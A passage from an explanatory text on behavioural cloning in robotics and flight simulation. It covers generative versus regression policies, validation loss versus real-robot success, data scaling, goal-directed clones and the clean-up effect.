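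Squared error works here, although it failed in front of the tree, because the network now also has the noisy action as an input, so it averages only over the recorded actions that could plausibly have produced it. Suppose the noisy value is 0.4, a little to the right. If ᾱ is 0.5, the value could have come from either −1 or +1, and the best estimate of the clean action is 0.51. If ᾱ is 0.9, the same value almost certainly came from +1, and the best estimate is 0.999. Each step therefore pushes the value further towards the side it is already on. A different random start could have led to −1.

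*Flow* policies work similarly. The developer draws a straight line from a random starting point z to the recorded action a, and the network learns to predict the direction a − z given a point on the line. To act, the clone starts from a new random point and follows the predicted directions for a few steps.

Both methods are slower than plain regression, which predicts one action and is trained with squared error. Regression runs the network once for each decision, while diffusion often runs it ten or twenty times. The delay can matter a good deal on a robot that has to react quickly.

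### Do these policies really keep both options?

Diffusion and flow policies, which can represent a whole distribution of actions and are often called generative policies, have been very successful in robotics since about 2023. Recent experiments contradict the obvious explanation suggested by the tree example, at least on the usual robot tests. That explanation is that these policies keep apart the different ways people do the same task, while regression averages them together. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) remark in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that diffusion policies rarely show clearly separate alternatives in practice, and report that their own did not either. They cite *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), which examined the question directly.

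Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with regression on 28 common tests. They used the same networks for both, because earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tests. Those were the tests that required the most precision, such as hanging a tool on a hook, rather than the ones with the most freedom of choice.

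They also checked whether the flow policy's actions split between equally good options. In one test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block from a state where going round the left or the right side was equally good. They drew many actions from the policy in this state, and all of them went to the same side. The actions also formed a single cluster at the start of a kitchen task, where the robot could begin with any of several jobs.

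Next they replaced the random draw with the average of 64 draws. Averaging would steer a policy that was undecided between left and right straight into the tree. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% for pushing the block, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen and from 80% to 76% for hanging the tool.

As a last check, Pan and colleagues recorded new demonstrations of the tool task from a trained policy that always took the same action in the same state, so regression had no differing actions to average. The flow policy still did better than regression, with 72% success against 64%. With the original human demonstrations, it had been 78% against 58%. They conclude that variety in the demonstrations can't explain the whole advantage, which seems right. But the advantage shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety may explain more of it on this task than they suggest.

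The options are probably missing because two demonstrations hardly ever contain the same observation. A camera picture or a list of joint angles has so many dimensions that the run that went left and the run that went right will differ in some detail just before the turn. A network, even one trained by regression, can then learn to go left in one case and right in the other, with a sharp switch in between. In the kitchen task, the regression policies did the jobs in about as many different orders as the flow policies.

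To find out why generative policies do better at precise work, Pan and colleagues built a policy with two steps. It predicts an action from the observation, multiplies this by 0.9, feeds it back in and predicts again. During training, the second step receives a mixture of nine parts recorded action and one part noise, and squared error scores both predictions against the recorded action. This policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so it can't represent several possible actions. Even so, it matched the flow policies in nearly every comparison. On ten long tasks from the LIBERO set it scored 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. It did worse than regression without the noise, and about the same as regression without the second step.

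The benefit therefore seems to come from correcting a noisy first attempt, with training at each step. Pan and colleagues found that in states slightly off the demonstrated course, the flow and two-step policies stayed closer to the kind of action the trainer took nearby. They can't yet explain why.

The averaging problem can still occur. Machado and Antonelo trained clones to drive in the simulator CARLA from a picture of the road seen from above, without telling them which way to go at intersections, so the same picture came with different actions. A single diffusion policy learned to turn both left and right, which regression failed to do. However, the evidence for varied routes consists of selected runs, and the plain diffusion policy drove inconsistently when there were several intersections. It became more reliable when Machado and Antonelo added an ordinary squared-error prediction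 during training and discarded that part of the network afterwards. It is probably more useful for a developer to ask whether several actions fit what the clone observes than whether the trainers behaved differently.

### Prediction error and task success

Developers usually train the clone on only some of the demonstrations and measure how well it predicts the actions in the rest. This *held-out* error shows whether the network has merely memorised its examples. Measuring it also takes far fewer resources than running trials on a robot, so developers may be tempted to use it to choose between clones.

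In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how well a policy's error on held-out demonstrations predicts its success on a real robot. A small robot arm had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, calculated their errors on 25 others, and compared these errors with the results of 930 trials on the real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

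In 96% of its trials the arm never moved. People had usually waited a moment before starting a demonstration, and in those frames the correct prediction is to keep still, so a clone that never starts gets them right. The held-out demonstrations contain no frames that would raise its error, because the person always started eventually. Cowling then cut the waiting time from the training data and retrained the diffusion policies. Success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while the held-out error got slightly worse.

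The comparison between policy types is not entirely fair, because Cowling measured each policy's error over the stretch of future actions it carries out before its next observation, and this stretch was shorter for the diffusion policy than for the others. But SmolVLA and π0.5 used stretches of equal length. After 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost the same, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm failed to start. In the trials where it did move, a lower held-out error went with more success. The light was also dimmer in the trials than in the recordings, which made the diffusion policy freeze more often, and held-out error on recordings made in good light can't measure that either. These results come from one task on one arm, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

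The training penalty of a diffusion policy is an even worse guide. On Cowling's held-out demonstrations, it rose during training to 3.5 to 5 times its early value, while the actions the policy finally produced stayed about as accurate or improved. Stopping when the penalty began to rise would have been far too early.

Another weakness of held-out error is that it counts every moment equally. A robot moving a bottle can carry it high or low without affecting the result, but it has to close its gripper in exactly the right place. Carrying takes up most of the recording and varies the most, so it contributes most of the average error. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to mark the short stretches that decide success, such as grasping and inserting, and measured the error only there, with some allowance for small differences in timing. The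 paper ranked 27 policies by error and by success in simulation. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with greater success. The correlation was −0.61 for ordinary squared error and −0.87 for the new measure. Among policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation for ordinary error was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more often.

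Huang and colleagues don't suggest that their measure can replace trials on a robot. It still uses only states from the trainer's own runs, and a clone that makes a mistake soon reaches states that those runs don't include.

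## Generalising to new situations from few demonstrations

Even a clone that makes no mistakes meets new states all the time, because no two runs are exactly alike. In a state absent from the data, the clone applies what it learned from recorded states it treats as similar. Whether this works depends on how the clone represents similarity.

### What the clone treats as similar

In a decision tree, two states are similar if they reach the same leaf. Bain and Sammut describe a clone's rules as dividing all possible states into regions, each labelled with the action the pilot typically took there. A simplified version of their elevator rule for a left turn has three regions. If the aircraft is banked by 2 degrees or less, the autopilot keeps the stick level. Between 2 and 10 degrees it pulls back gently, and above 10 degrees it pulls back a little more.

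The rule doesn't use altitude, so the clone turns the same way at altitudes where nobody flew, which is probably right. However, the last region has no outer limit, so it includes a bank of 80 degrees as well as one of 12, although no sensible pilot would have recorded anything at 80. The clone would respond to both with the same moderate pull, and nothing in the tree marks the 80-degree bank as unfamiliar.

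A neural network's layers turn an observation, such as a picture, into new lists of numbers, called *features*, and the network calculates the action from the last of these lists. Two pictures with nearly the same features lead to nearly the same action, even if they look quite different to a person. The network learns its features during training, so a policy trained on the same demonstrations can generalise well or badly depending on which features it learned.

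*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested a robot arm on pouring water from a bottle into a mug, in rooms and with objects that were not in its demonstrations. Testers scored each attempt from 0 to 1. The team kept the demonstrations the same and varied the part of the network that processes the pictures. A large image network trained first on ordinary photographs and then on the demonstrations scored 0.90. The same network scored 0.03 when trained only on the demonstrations, and 0.00 when its features from the photographs were left unchanged. Apparently the network learned to tell objects and backgrounds apart from the photographs, then learned which of these differences matter for pouring from the demonstrations. Enlarging the part that calculates the action had no comparable effect on the score.

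He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, examined what a diffusion policy does between its recorded examples. They demonstrated grasping a cup 30 times, each time with the cup in a different place, and then put the cup in places between these. One might expect the policy to blend the neighbouring demonstrations. Instead, it replayed one of them almost exactly. They measured this with the score

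S = 1 − (distance to the nearest demonstration) / (distance between the two nearest demonstrations),

which is 1 for a perfect replay and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two. The scores were close to 1 even when the team replaced the picture from the room camera with a photograph of a cat or a dog. With such unfamiliar pictures, the policy tended to fall back on the same one or two demonstrations. (The camera on the robot's wrist still gave it a real picture, so it wasn't acting on the cat alone.)

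He et al. concluded that the diffusion policy works like a lookup table, and built a lookup table to compare with it. The table turns the current pictures into features, finds the recorded moment with the most similar features, and plays back the actions that followed. It succeeded every time on the trained cup positions, as the diffusion policy did, and took about 0.3% of the diffusion policy's computing time. A version that compared raw pixels instead of learned features succeeded in only 63% of its attempts. The lookup table can also signal when even the best match is poor, which the diffusion policy did not do.

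A policy that replays old movements can still handle a new situation, because it gets a new observation after each stretch of actions and may switch to a recorded movement that fits better. The experiment covered one task with very few demonstrations, and He and colleagues expect that much larger collections could lead to real blending. But with the small collections common in robotics, a clone can apparently work well without learning any general rule for reaching a cup.

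### Why a few runs can be enough

A half-minute demonstration recorded at 20 entries a second supplies 600 state-action pairs, each of which gives the clone a reasonable action for one state. In reinforcement learning, a half-minute attempt may produce a single number, for success or failure, and the program has to work out which of its 600 actions were responsible. Early on, the program will mostly fail and learn little from each attempt.

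The trainer has also already searched for actions that work. Of all the ways to move an arm, very few end with a cup in the gripper. The demonstrations stay within the small part of the possible states that is useful for the task, and the clone only has to act well there. This is how two ten-second runs could be enough for Zalar's pole. However, 600 pairs provide fewer than 600 distinct examples, because neighbouring pairs are nearly the same. If the cup stays in one place throughout a run, the run contains only one example of a cup position.

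*AeroManip-VLA* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compares cloning and reinforcement learning on the same task, in which a simulated drone with a gripper had to fly to an object, grasp it and lift it. The trainer was a program that could read the objects' exact positions from the simulator. A clone of this program came close to its success rate after training on 67,000 to 81,000 recorded steps, about as many as one round of 256 flights produces. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, needed millions of practice steps and still succeeded less often than the trainer.

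These numbers don't include the work of building the trainer, which had to be done before any cloning could start. The trainer combined hand-written rules, route planning and components trained on data. The team also did only one training run per method.

Practice did make the PPO policy faster, however. In one of the two settings, its successful flights took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.8 seconds for the trainer and its clone. The clone followed the trainer's route, flying above the object and then descending, while the PPO policy approached from many directions. The PPO policy was also rougher. It let go of objects while still moving, and in the same setting 57% of the cracker boxes fell over. A clone does not have to search for a way to do the task, because it learns one from the demonstrations, but it is also limited to what the trainer found.

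How well reinforcement learning compares with cloning depends a good deal on the reward. In *Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations* (2022), people demonstrated tasks in virtual reality. Cloning alone was nearly perfect at opening a drawer and a door, but less consistent at pouring from a cup. Reinforcement learning with only sparse rewards succeeded only at opening the drawer. However, cloning became much harder when the objects started in random positions.

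*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) tested behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning on navigating to a goal in unfamiliar scenes. The cloned policy learned from a program that always takes the shortest path. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning generalises better. A likely reason is that a program learning by practice enters dead ends and has to get out of them, while a shortest path never enters one. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of practice, though. The paper cites earlier work in which PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, became almost perfect in unfamiliar scenes after 2.5 billion steps.

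### How many demonstrations

The number of demonstrations a task needs varies widely. *RoboCopilot* (2025) gives a range of about ten for simple picking to a thousand. ACT, a 2023 method for two-armed robots, made about 50 demonstrations per task a common reference point, although larger projects have often used more. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that several well-known systems that learned many tasks at once averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. One project with two-armed robots suggested a need for about 8,000.

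Dreczkowski and colleagues spent 17 hours demonstrating 1,000 everyday tasks to a robot arm, once each, with 402 objects. They then tested the robot twice on every task, with other objects nearby, changing light, and the task's object in a new place and turned by up to 45 degrees. The robot succeeded in 78.25% of these trials. On 100 further tasks, which required the same kinds of skill with new objects, it succeeded in 68%.

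The system behind these results, MT3, differs from an ordinary clone because it looks up a demonstration and replays it. The lookup is much like that in He and colleagues' table, but it happens only once, before the robot starts to move. MT3 uses the written task description to select demonstrations of the same kind of action, then chooses the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object on the table. It calculates how the new object is turned relative to the old one, moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point, and replays the recorded motion. The single demonstration was also not the system's only source of learning, because it used existing image models to find the object in the picture.

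The team also trained an ordinary clone, a single network that learned whole movements, and compared it with MT3 on 20 tasks. MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than the clone with 50. The test was difficult for the clone because the objects could lie anywhere on a large part of the table and point in any direction. MT3 calculated the rotation needed, while the clone had to learn from examples how to adjust its movements when an object was rotated.

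As the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 50, the clone improved faster than the methods with more built-in structure, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough data. It also benefited more from variety. It did about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 spread over 12. MT3 can't combine demonstrations in this way because it always replays just one, even when the right movement lies between two recorded ones.

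MT3's failures often came from how it measured similarity. It compared objects by their overall shape, so it sometimes missed a kettle's small spout and reached for the kettle from the wrong side, as if it pointed the other way. It replayed the motion without looking again, so it could not correct such a mistake, and it had trouble with soft objects, which respond differently each time.

### Pre-training

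A policy can also learn a new task from few demonstrations if it has already been trained on many other tasks. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) proposed this for stacking blocks. Its network was trained on pairs of demonstrations from many tasks so that it could later perform a new task from a single demonstration. Developers now usually take a simpler approach, first fitting one large policy to demonstrations of hundreds of tasks (*pre-training*) and then training it further on demonstrations of the new task (*fine-tuning*).

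In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute tested how much training on many tasks helps a policy. It trained one policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public robot data, and compared it with separate policies trained from scratch for each task. The people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing.

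On five difficult simulated tasks absent from the pre-training data, the fine-tuned policy needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the policies trained from scratch, an estimate based on measurements at several amounts of data. The team repeated the comparison on a real robot that had to set a breakfast table. The fine-tuned policy got further with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them. The policy trained from scratch never completed the task.

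Pre-training also helped when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks in the pre-training data, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under altered conditions. But there were odd exceptions. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in turning a cup upside down in only a third of the trials, because the robot never moved in almost half of them.

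The figure "15% of the demonstrations" covers only the new task and excludes the 1,700 hours of pre-training data. Those hours are worth collecting if many later tasks can share them. When there was little data for the new task, every increase in pre-training data improved the result. The Toyota team found that a smaller pre-training set may be enough if the new task has plenty of its own data.

The drone benchmark included Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, two generalist policies pre-trained on large collections of robot data. The team fine-tuned them on its own drone demonstrations and trained ACT and a diffusion policy on the same task. Across picking up and putting down eight objects, the average success rate was 29.5% for ACT, 33.9% for the diffusion policy, 38.9% for π0 and 44.6% for π0.5. Most of the difference between ACT and π0.5 came from putting objects down, where ACT averaged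 55% and π0.5 averaged 78%. Both were poor at picking objects up in flight, averaging about 4% and 12%. Pre-training on ground-based arms apparently helped π0.5 somewhat, but did not teach it to grasp objects while hovering.

### New places and objects instead of repetitions

A team that can collect a thousand demonstrations could repeat the task a thousand times in the laboratory, or carry the equipment into many rooms and do it a few times in each. The 2024 scaling study with the water bottle tested this choice more thoroughly than most, with over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots.

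In one experiment, the team kept the room the same, increased the number of different objects in the demonstrations from 1 to 32, and tested the clones on eight other objects. With eight training objects, the score was already above 0.8 for both pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, and with 32 it was above 0.9. In another experiment, the team kept the object the same and varied the room. Adding rooms also raised the scores, but more slowly. A new room changes the light, the background and everything else on the table at once, so it presumably differs more from the demonstrations than a new object does.

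The team paired each room with its own object and increased the total number of demonstrations. The score levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400 in total with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. The team therefore recommends collecting about 50 demonstrations in each room before moving to a new one. Using several objects in the same room helped when there were only a few rooms, but made almost no difference with 16.

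Following this recipe, four people with hand-held grippers spent one afternoon collecting demonstrations for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. In eight new rooms, with two new objects in each, the clones succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials. The success rates for the pouring and mouse tasks were 85% and 92.5%. These are good results for unfamiliar rooms, but each task still required about 1,600 demonstrations.

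The scores roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β · Xᵅ

X is the number of room-object pairs, β is a constant, and α is a negative number fitted to the results. Such a curve falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For the mouse task, 32 pairs gave a score of about 0.93. According to the fitted curve, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The curve was fitted to only six points and nobody has tested this prediction, but it gives an idea of how much more data it could take to eliminate the last few failures.

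More recent work also found that variety helps. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) used 1,000 cup-stacking demonstrations each time, spread over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. The more worlds there were, the better the clones did in 100 new scenes, so the benefit can't have come from the amount of data. *EgoVerse* (2026) found the same with a fixed four hours of recordings of people folding clothes and putting cups on saucers. However, it measured prediction error on recordings from unfamiliar scenes, and a low error doesn't guarantee success, as Cowling's frozen robot arm showed.

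Varying one aspect of the training data mostly helps a policy generalise in that aspect. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) gave an existing robot policy further training on one object in an increasing number of scenes. With one of the two training methods tested, success in new scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points, but the policy at first became worse with new objects. Training on more objects improved performance on new objects only once there were at least eight. The policies in this experiment were not plain clones, but the explanation probably applies to clones too. If every demonstration shows the same bottle, the data doesn't distinguish features that all bottles share from those peculiar to that one, so a clone can learn the wrong features.

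Recording robot demonstrations in many places takes a lot of work. DROID, a well-known robot collection, took 50 people 12 months to record 350 hours in 564 scenes. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) instead provides 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people who wore a phone on their heads while doing their own work, from wiring to hairdressing. This is far more variety than any robot collection has, but the recordings contain no robot actions, and the first release includes no test of how much they help a robot.

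### Rules without goals

Demonstrations in more rooms and with more bottles widen the range of situations familiar to a clone, but it can still fail entirely outside that range. Bain and Sammut attribute this weakness to the form of the clone's rules, which don't represent what the actions are for. The clone therefore can't choose an action for its effect in an unfamiliar situation.

For example, the rule that banks the aircraft in the left turn stops the turn at a heading of 114, because that is about where the pilots had to stop to get back to the runway. If the runway had moved, a pilot would turn further, but the clone would still stop at 114, and more practice on the original flight plan would not change that.

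Bain and Sammut's remedy was GRAIL (Goal-directed Reactive Abduction from Inductive Learning), which learns two sets of rules from the recordings. One set describes the pilot's goals, such as the nose angle the pilot was trying to reach at each point of the flight. The other describes the effects of control movements, such as how fast the nose rises when the stick moves back by a certain amount.

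The goals that GRAIL learned for the nose angle during take-off were these:

| Situation | Desired nose angle |
|---|---|
| Still short of a certain point on the runway | 0° |
| Past that point, up to 68 feet | 2°, then 4° |
| 68 to 1,919 feet | 10° |
| 1,919 to 1,999 feet | 4° |
| Above 1,999 feet | 2° |

This recognisably describes a take-off, with a steady climb and a gradual levelling out at 2,000 feet. The 1992 rule for the same stage consisted only of stick movements, so a reader had to guess their purpose.

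The effects rules for the elevator were just as short. Pulling back the stick to set the elevator to −0.28 raises the nose at a speed of 3, in the simulator's units. A setting of −0.19 raises it at a speed of 1, 0 keeps it where it is, and 0.9 lowers it at a speed of 1.

The controller subtracts the current angle from the desired one and uses the difference as the desired speed. It then picks the rule that produces the closest speed. Suppose the nose is at 4 degrees and should be at 10. The difference is 60, because the simulator counts in tenths of a degree. No rule produces a speed that high, so the controller picks the rule for the nearest speed, 3, and sets the elevator to −0.28. Once the nose is within a tenth of a degree of its goal, the rule for a speed of 1 fits best, and at the goal the stick returns to the centre. The controller repeats this calculation about five times a second.

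For take-off, GRAIL needed 1 demonstration instead of 30, and its rules took up 65 lines of code instead of 221. The amount of data fell by less than the number of demonstrations, from 1,804 entries to 1,014, because GRAIL recorded at a fixed rate and not only when a control moved. Learning from one flight is still impressive, since 30 flights contain many more small differences in how a take-off can go.

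GRAIL was less successful at landing. It approached the runway reasonably well but had not matched the older clone's ability to land, although it used only 5 demonstrations instead of 30 and 680 lines instead of 8,542. Bain and Sammut hoped that GRAIL would cope better with changed starting conditions, but they had not yet shown this. Its goals still depended on distances from one particular runway.

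### Learning how the aircraft responds

Šuc and Bratko (2000), in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, argued for a similar split. They called the usual clone a direct controller because it maps states directly to actions. Their indirect controllers separately learn the path the operator tries to follow and how the controlled system responds to actions. They used an analysis of the learner's errors to support their claim that direct controllers are often brittle and that the split usually works better.

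Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, wrote the indirect controller as a formula:

action = the A that minimises diff(model(state, A), trajectory)

The model predicts the state that would follow from each possible action A, and the controller chooses the action whose result is closest to the desired path. The model of the aircraft could be very simple. Linear regression on three example flights gave this prediction for the roll angle r one second later:

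r(next) = 0.994 r − 0.003 v + 2.773 x + 0.155

Here v is the airspeed and x is the sideways position of the stick. According to the formula, the aircraft keeps almost all of its current roll and adds about 2.8 degrees for each unit of stick. The formula is approximate, but the controller corrects itself by reading the new state and choosing again. In the team's earlier experiments, errors in the model did little harm as long as the direction of each effect was right.

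The argument for separating the model of the aircraft from the desired path is that the two generalise differently. An aircraft responds to the stick in much the same way whether it is heading towards the runway or away from it, so what the model learns in one place is useful in another. Even clumsy flying shows how the aircraft responds. Only the desired path depends on the task. A direct clone learns both together, so it has to relearn the right stick position for every new combination of place and task.

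In the 2004 experiments, pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows in the sky". The steering strategy learned from one pilot had two rules. The further left the next window was, the more the aircraft should bank left, and the higher the window, the more it should climb. These rules use the window's direction, not its position on the map, so they still make sense if the window is moved. The airspeed rules, however, used positions relative to the runway, and Šuc and colleagues warn that they may not suit another flight plan.

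Measuring the state relative to a goal also changes which situations count as similar. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, used this for level left turns in a simulated F-16, where the desired altitude, bank angle and final heading varied between turns. The clone received the difference from the desired altitude instead of the altitude itself, so turns at different heights could serve as examples of the same skill. It learned when a correction was necessary and how large it should be. The clone completed all 90 test missions without crashing, including 45 whose recordings it had not learned from. But Camacho and Brazdil supplied the goals for each manoeuvre, which is easier than learning them, as GRAIL tried to do.

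Isaac and Sammut later trained a clone to fly a more realistic aircraft. It learned both the goals and how to reach them. The clone flew in turbulence and could reuse the manoeuvres it had learned on a flight path that also included new manoeuvres.

All these systems depended on people to choose suitable variables. Bain and Sammut found it convenient to set goals for the nose angle but to learn effects on how fast that angle changes, and they admit that such choices take knowledge of the subject or some trial and error. This is manageable for an aircraft with about twenty measurements, but a camera picture has no such short list of variables. That may be one reason why most later work returned to direct clones and tried to make more situations familiar by collecting more data. Many recent robot policies do receive a goal, as a written instruction such as "fold the towel", but they still have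 to learn from the demonstrations which movements will get the towel folded.

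## When the clone is more consistent than its trainer

Trainers get tired, press the wrong key or react late, and the recorder stores their mistakes along with their good actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that people are often confused about how a program trained only to mimic an expert could outperform that expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that imitation methods reproduce a poor trainer's mistakes unless they account for them, and it adds a reward to do better than the trainer.

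In the 1990s, researchers sometimes found that a clone trained without any reward controlled a pole or an aircraft more steadily than the person whose actions it was trained on. They called this the *clean-up effect*. Their explanation was that fitting discards a trainer's scattered mistakes. If a pilot occasionally pushes the stick the wrong way, the recordings contain many more correct actions in similar states, and the fitted policy follows those. The policy still learns a mistake that the pilot makes most of the time.

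### Five recordings of each choice

Suppose a trainer has to choose between two actions and picks the right one 80% of the time, with each choice independent of the others. The recordings contain five of these choices in the same state, and the clone takes whichever action occurs most often among them. It is right if at least three of the five recorded choices were right, which has the probability

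10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942.

So the clone is right 94.2% of the time, although every example came from a trainer who is right 80% of the time.

The difference grows when a task requires several correct decisions in a row. If a run consists of ten decisions and any mistake ruins it, the trainer succeeds in 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of runs, and the clone in 0.942¹⁰, or about 55%.

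That 55% is an average over many possible sets of recordings. Each clone learns one action for each of the ten states and always repeats it. If every run has the same ten states, a given clone succeeds either every time or never, and 55% is the chance that it succeeds every time.

Now suppose that in one of the ten states the trainer has a bad habit and picks the wrong action 60% of the time. With five recordings of this state, the clone picks the right action there only 31.7% of the time, which is less often than the trainer does. As the number of recordings grows, the majority becomes more and more certain to be wrong. The chances of completing all ten decisions are then:

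| | Right 80% of the time in all ten states | Right 40% of the time in one state, 80% in the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| Clone, 5 recordings of each state | 55% | 19% |
| Clone, 25 recordings of each state | 99.6% | 15% |
| Clone, 101 recordings of each state | nearly 100% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, more data makes the clone worse. The trainer gets through the difficult state in two runs out of five, while a clone with plenty of data always fails there.

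The same thing happens with continuous actions. Say the trainer's steering angle differs from the best one by a constant amount b, plus a random scatter with standard deviation σ. The trainer's mean squared error is b² + σ². A clone that averages n independent recordings of the same state has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

With 25 recordings, a typical scatter of 2 degrees shrinks to 0.4 degrees. The constant part b remains however many recordings there are.

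Both calculations assume that the mistakes are independent, but mistakes in neighbouring log entries rarely are. A driver who looks away for a second produces twenty or more consecutive wrong entries, which are one mistake recorded many times. Training on a thousand state-action pairs from a single run may therefore remove much less of the trainer's error than the formulas predict.

### Sampling or taking the likeliest action

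A policy fitted by log loss gives a probability to each action. With unlimited data, the policy in the example would give the right action a probability of 0.8, because the trainer chooses it 80% of the time. If the clone then draws its action at random from these probabilities, it makes mistakes as often as the trainer and completes 10.7% of its runs. It becomes more consistent than the trainer only if it always takes the most likely action, or at least takes it more than 80% of the time.

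Developers of language models control this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. In the usual version, the clone raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, or 94% and 6% after rescaling. At τ = 0.25, the right action has a probability of 99.6%. As τ approaches zero, the clone gets closer to always taking the most likely action.

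The decision trees of the 1990s had no such setting. C4.5 labels each leaf with the most common action among its examples, so the clone always took that action, and pruning based each label on more examples. Regression averages the actions instead. This removes scatter, but if the trainer sometimes steers left around a tree in the road and sometimes right, the average steers into it. Diffusion and flow policies draw their actions at random, so in principle they can reproduce a trainer's slips. In practice the draws may hardly differ, as Pan and colleagues found when they averaged them.

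### Poles, aircraft, cranes and a production line

The effect first appeared in pole balancing, in the 1990 study by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie. Bain and Sammut later reported it for the flight simulator too. They attribute it to pruning, which removes the trainer's slips and leaves a rule that "flies very smoothly". This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of how the clones flew. The team could have tested it by comparing the smoothness of heavily and lightly pruned trees, or by adding artificial slips to the log to see whether they disappeared.

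The evidence from the 1992 flights is also informal. Sammut and colleagues observed that the clone approached the runway more steadily than its trainer, but they did not measure the difference. The autopilot's controls were smoothed by a buffer that averaged five values at a time, which reduces a one-step jerk of the stick to a fifth of its size and independent jitter to about 45% (1/√5). The pilots' stick movements were not smoothed, and a fair comparison would have averaged them in the same way.

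Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, found the effect in a more demanding simulator of an F-16 fighter. Camacho's autopilot consisted of 72 learned behaviours, divided by stage and by control much as in the 1992 study. The autopilots flew the F-16 "under tighter control" than their trainer did.

*Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* ("Behavioural cloning with machine learning methods"), by Urbančič and Bratko (1995), also lists a container crane, which the two had studied in 1994, and job scheduling, which Kibira had studied in 1993. Urbančič and Bratko write that in each of the four areas it was possible to produce a clone that did the task better "in a certain sense" than the person it had learned from.

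A clone may improve on its trainer in one respect while doing worse in another. A crane operator, for example, can be fast, keep the load from swinging, or stop exactly at the target. Urbančič and Bratko report that success depended heavily on the learning program's settings, and that researchers had to find a suitable reaction delay by systematic trial. So they typically produced many clones before they had a good one. If a team tries many settings in the simulator and keeps the clone that performs best, it uses information about success that isn't in the recordings. Some of the improvement then comes from the team's selection rather than from the trainer's usual actions outvoting the mistakes.

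Kibira's scheduler had more data than most of these clones. It learned from 200 recorded shifts on a simulated production line, and its test lasted 25 shifts. An average over 25 shifts is uncertain by about a fifth of the normal variation between shifts, so the test could detect a large improvement but not a small one.

Two years later, Bratko wrote more cautiously that the effect had been "occasionally observed" in all the areas. This is probably the fairest summary of the early work. The effect appeared in tasks as different as flying and scheduling, so it was unlikely to be a quirk of one simulator, but researchers could not rely on it.

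More consistent control also doesn't have to look smoother. Zalar's pole clone kept the pole up reliably, even though it switched direction about five times as often as he did. Judging it by the steadiness of its pushes would have made it seem much worse than its trainer.

### Aerobatics by amateurs

A more recent test was larger and used an explicit score. For *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) asked 25 volunteers to fly three manoeuvres in Microsoft Flight Simulator X. The volunteers were students and university staff, and some had never used a flight simulator. In the Immelmann, the aircraft flies half a loop upwards and then rolls upright. In the Split-S, it rolls upside down and flies half a loop downwards. In the Half Cuban Eight, it flies five eighths of a loop, rolls upright while descending at 45 degrees, and levels out. The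 team collected 162 examples of the Immelmann, 153 of the Split-S and 157 of the Half Cuban Eight.

Each example received an error score, a weighted sum of measurements such as how far the aircraft strayed from its original vertical plane, how closely its path matched a half circle, and whether it rolled too far. For each manoeuvre, the team trained one clone on all the examples and three others on the best 90%, 75% and 60%. The clones were neural networks with a short memory, and they controlled only the elevator and the ailerons (the flaps on the wings that make the aircraft roll). Each clone then flew its manoeuvre five times.

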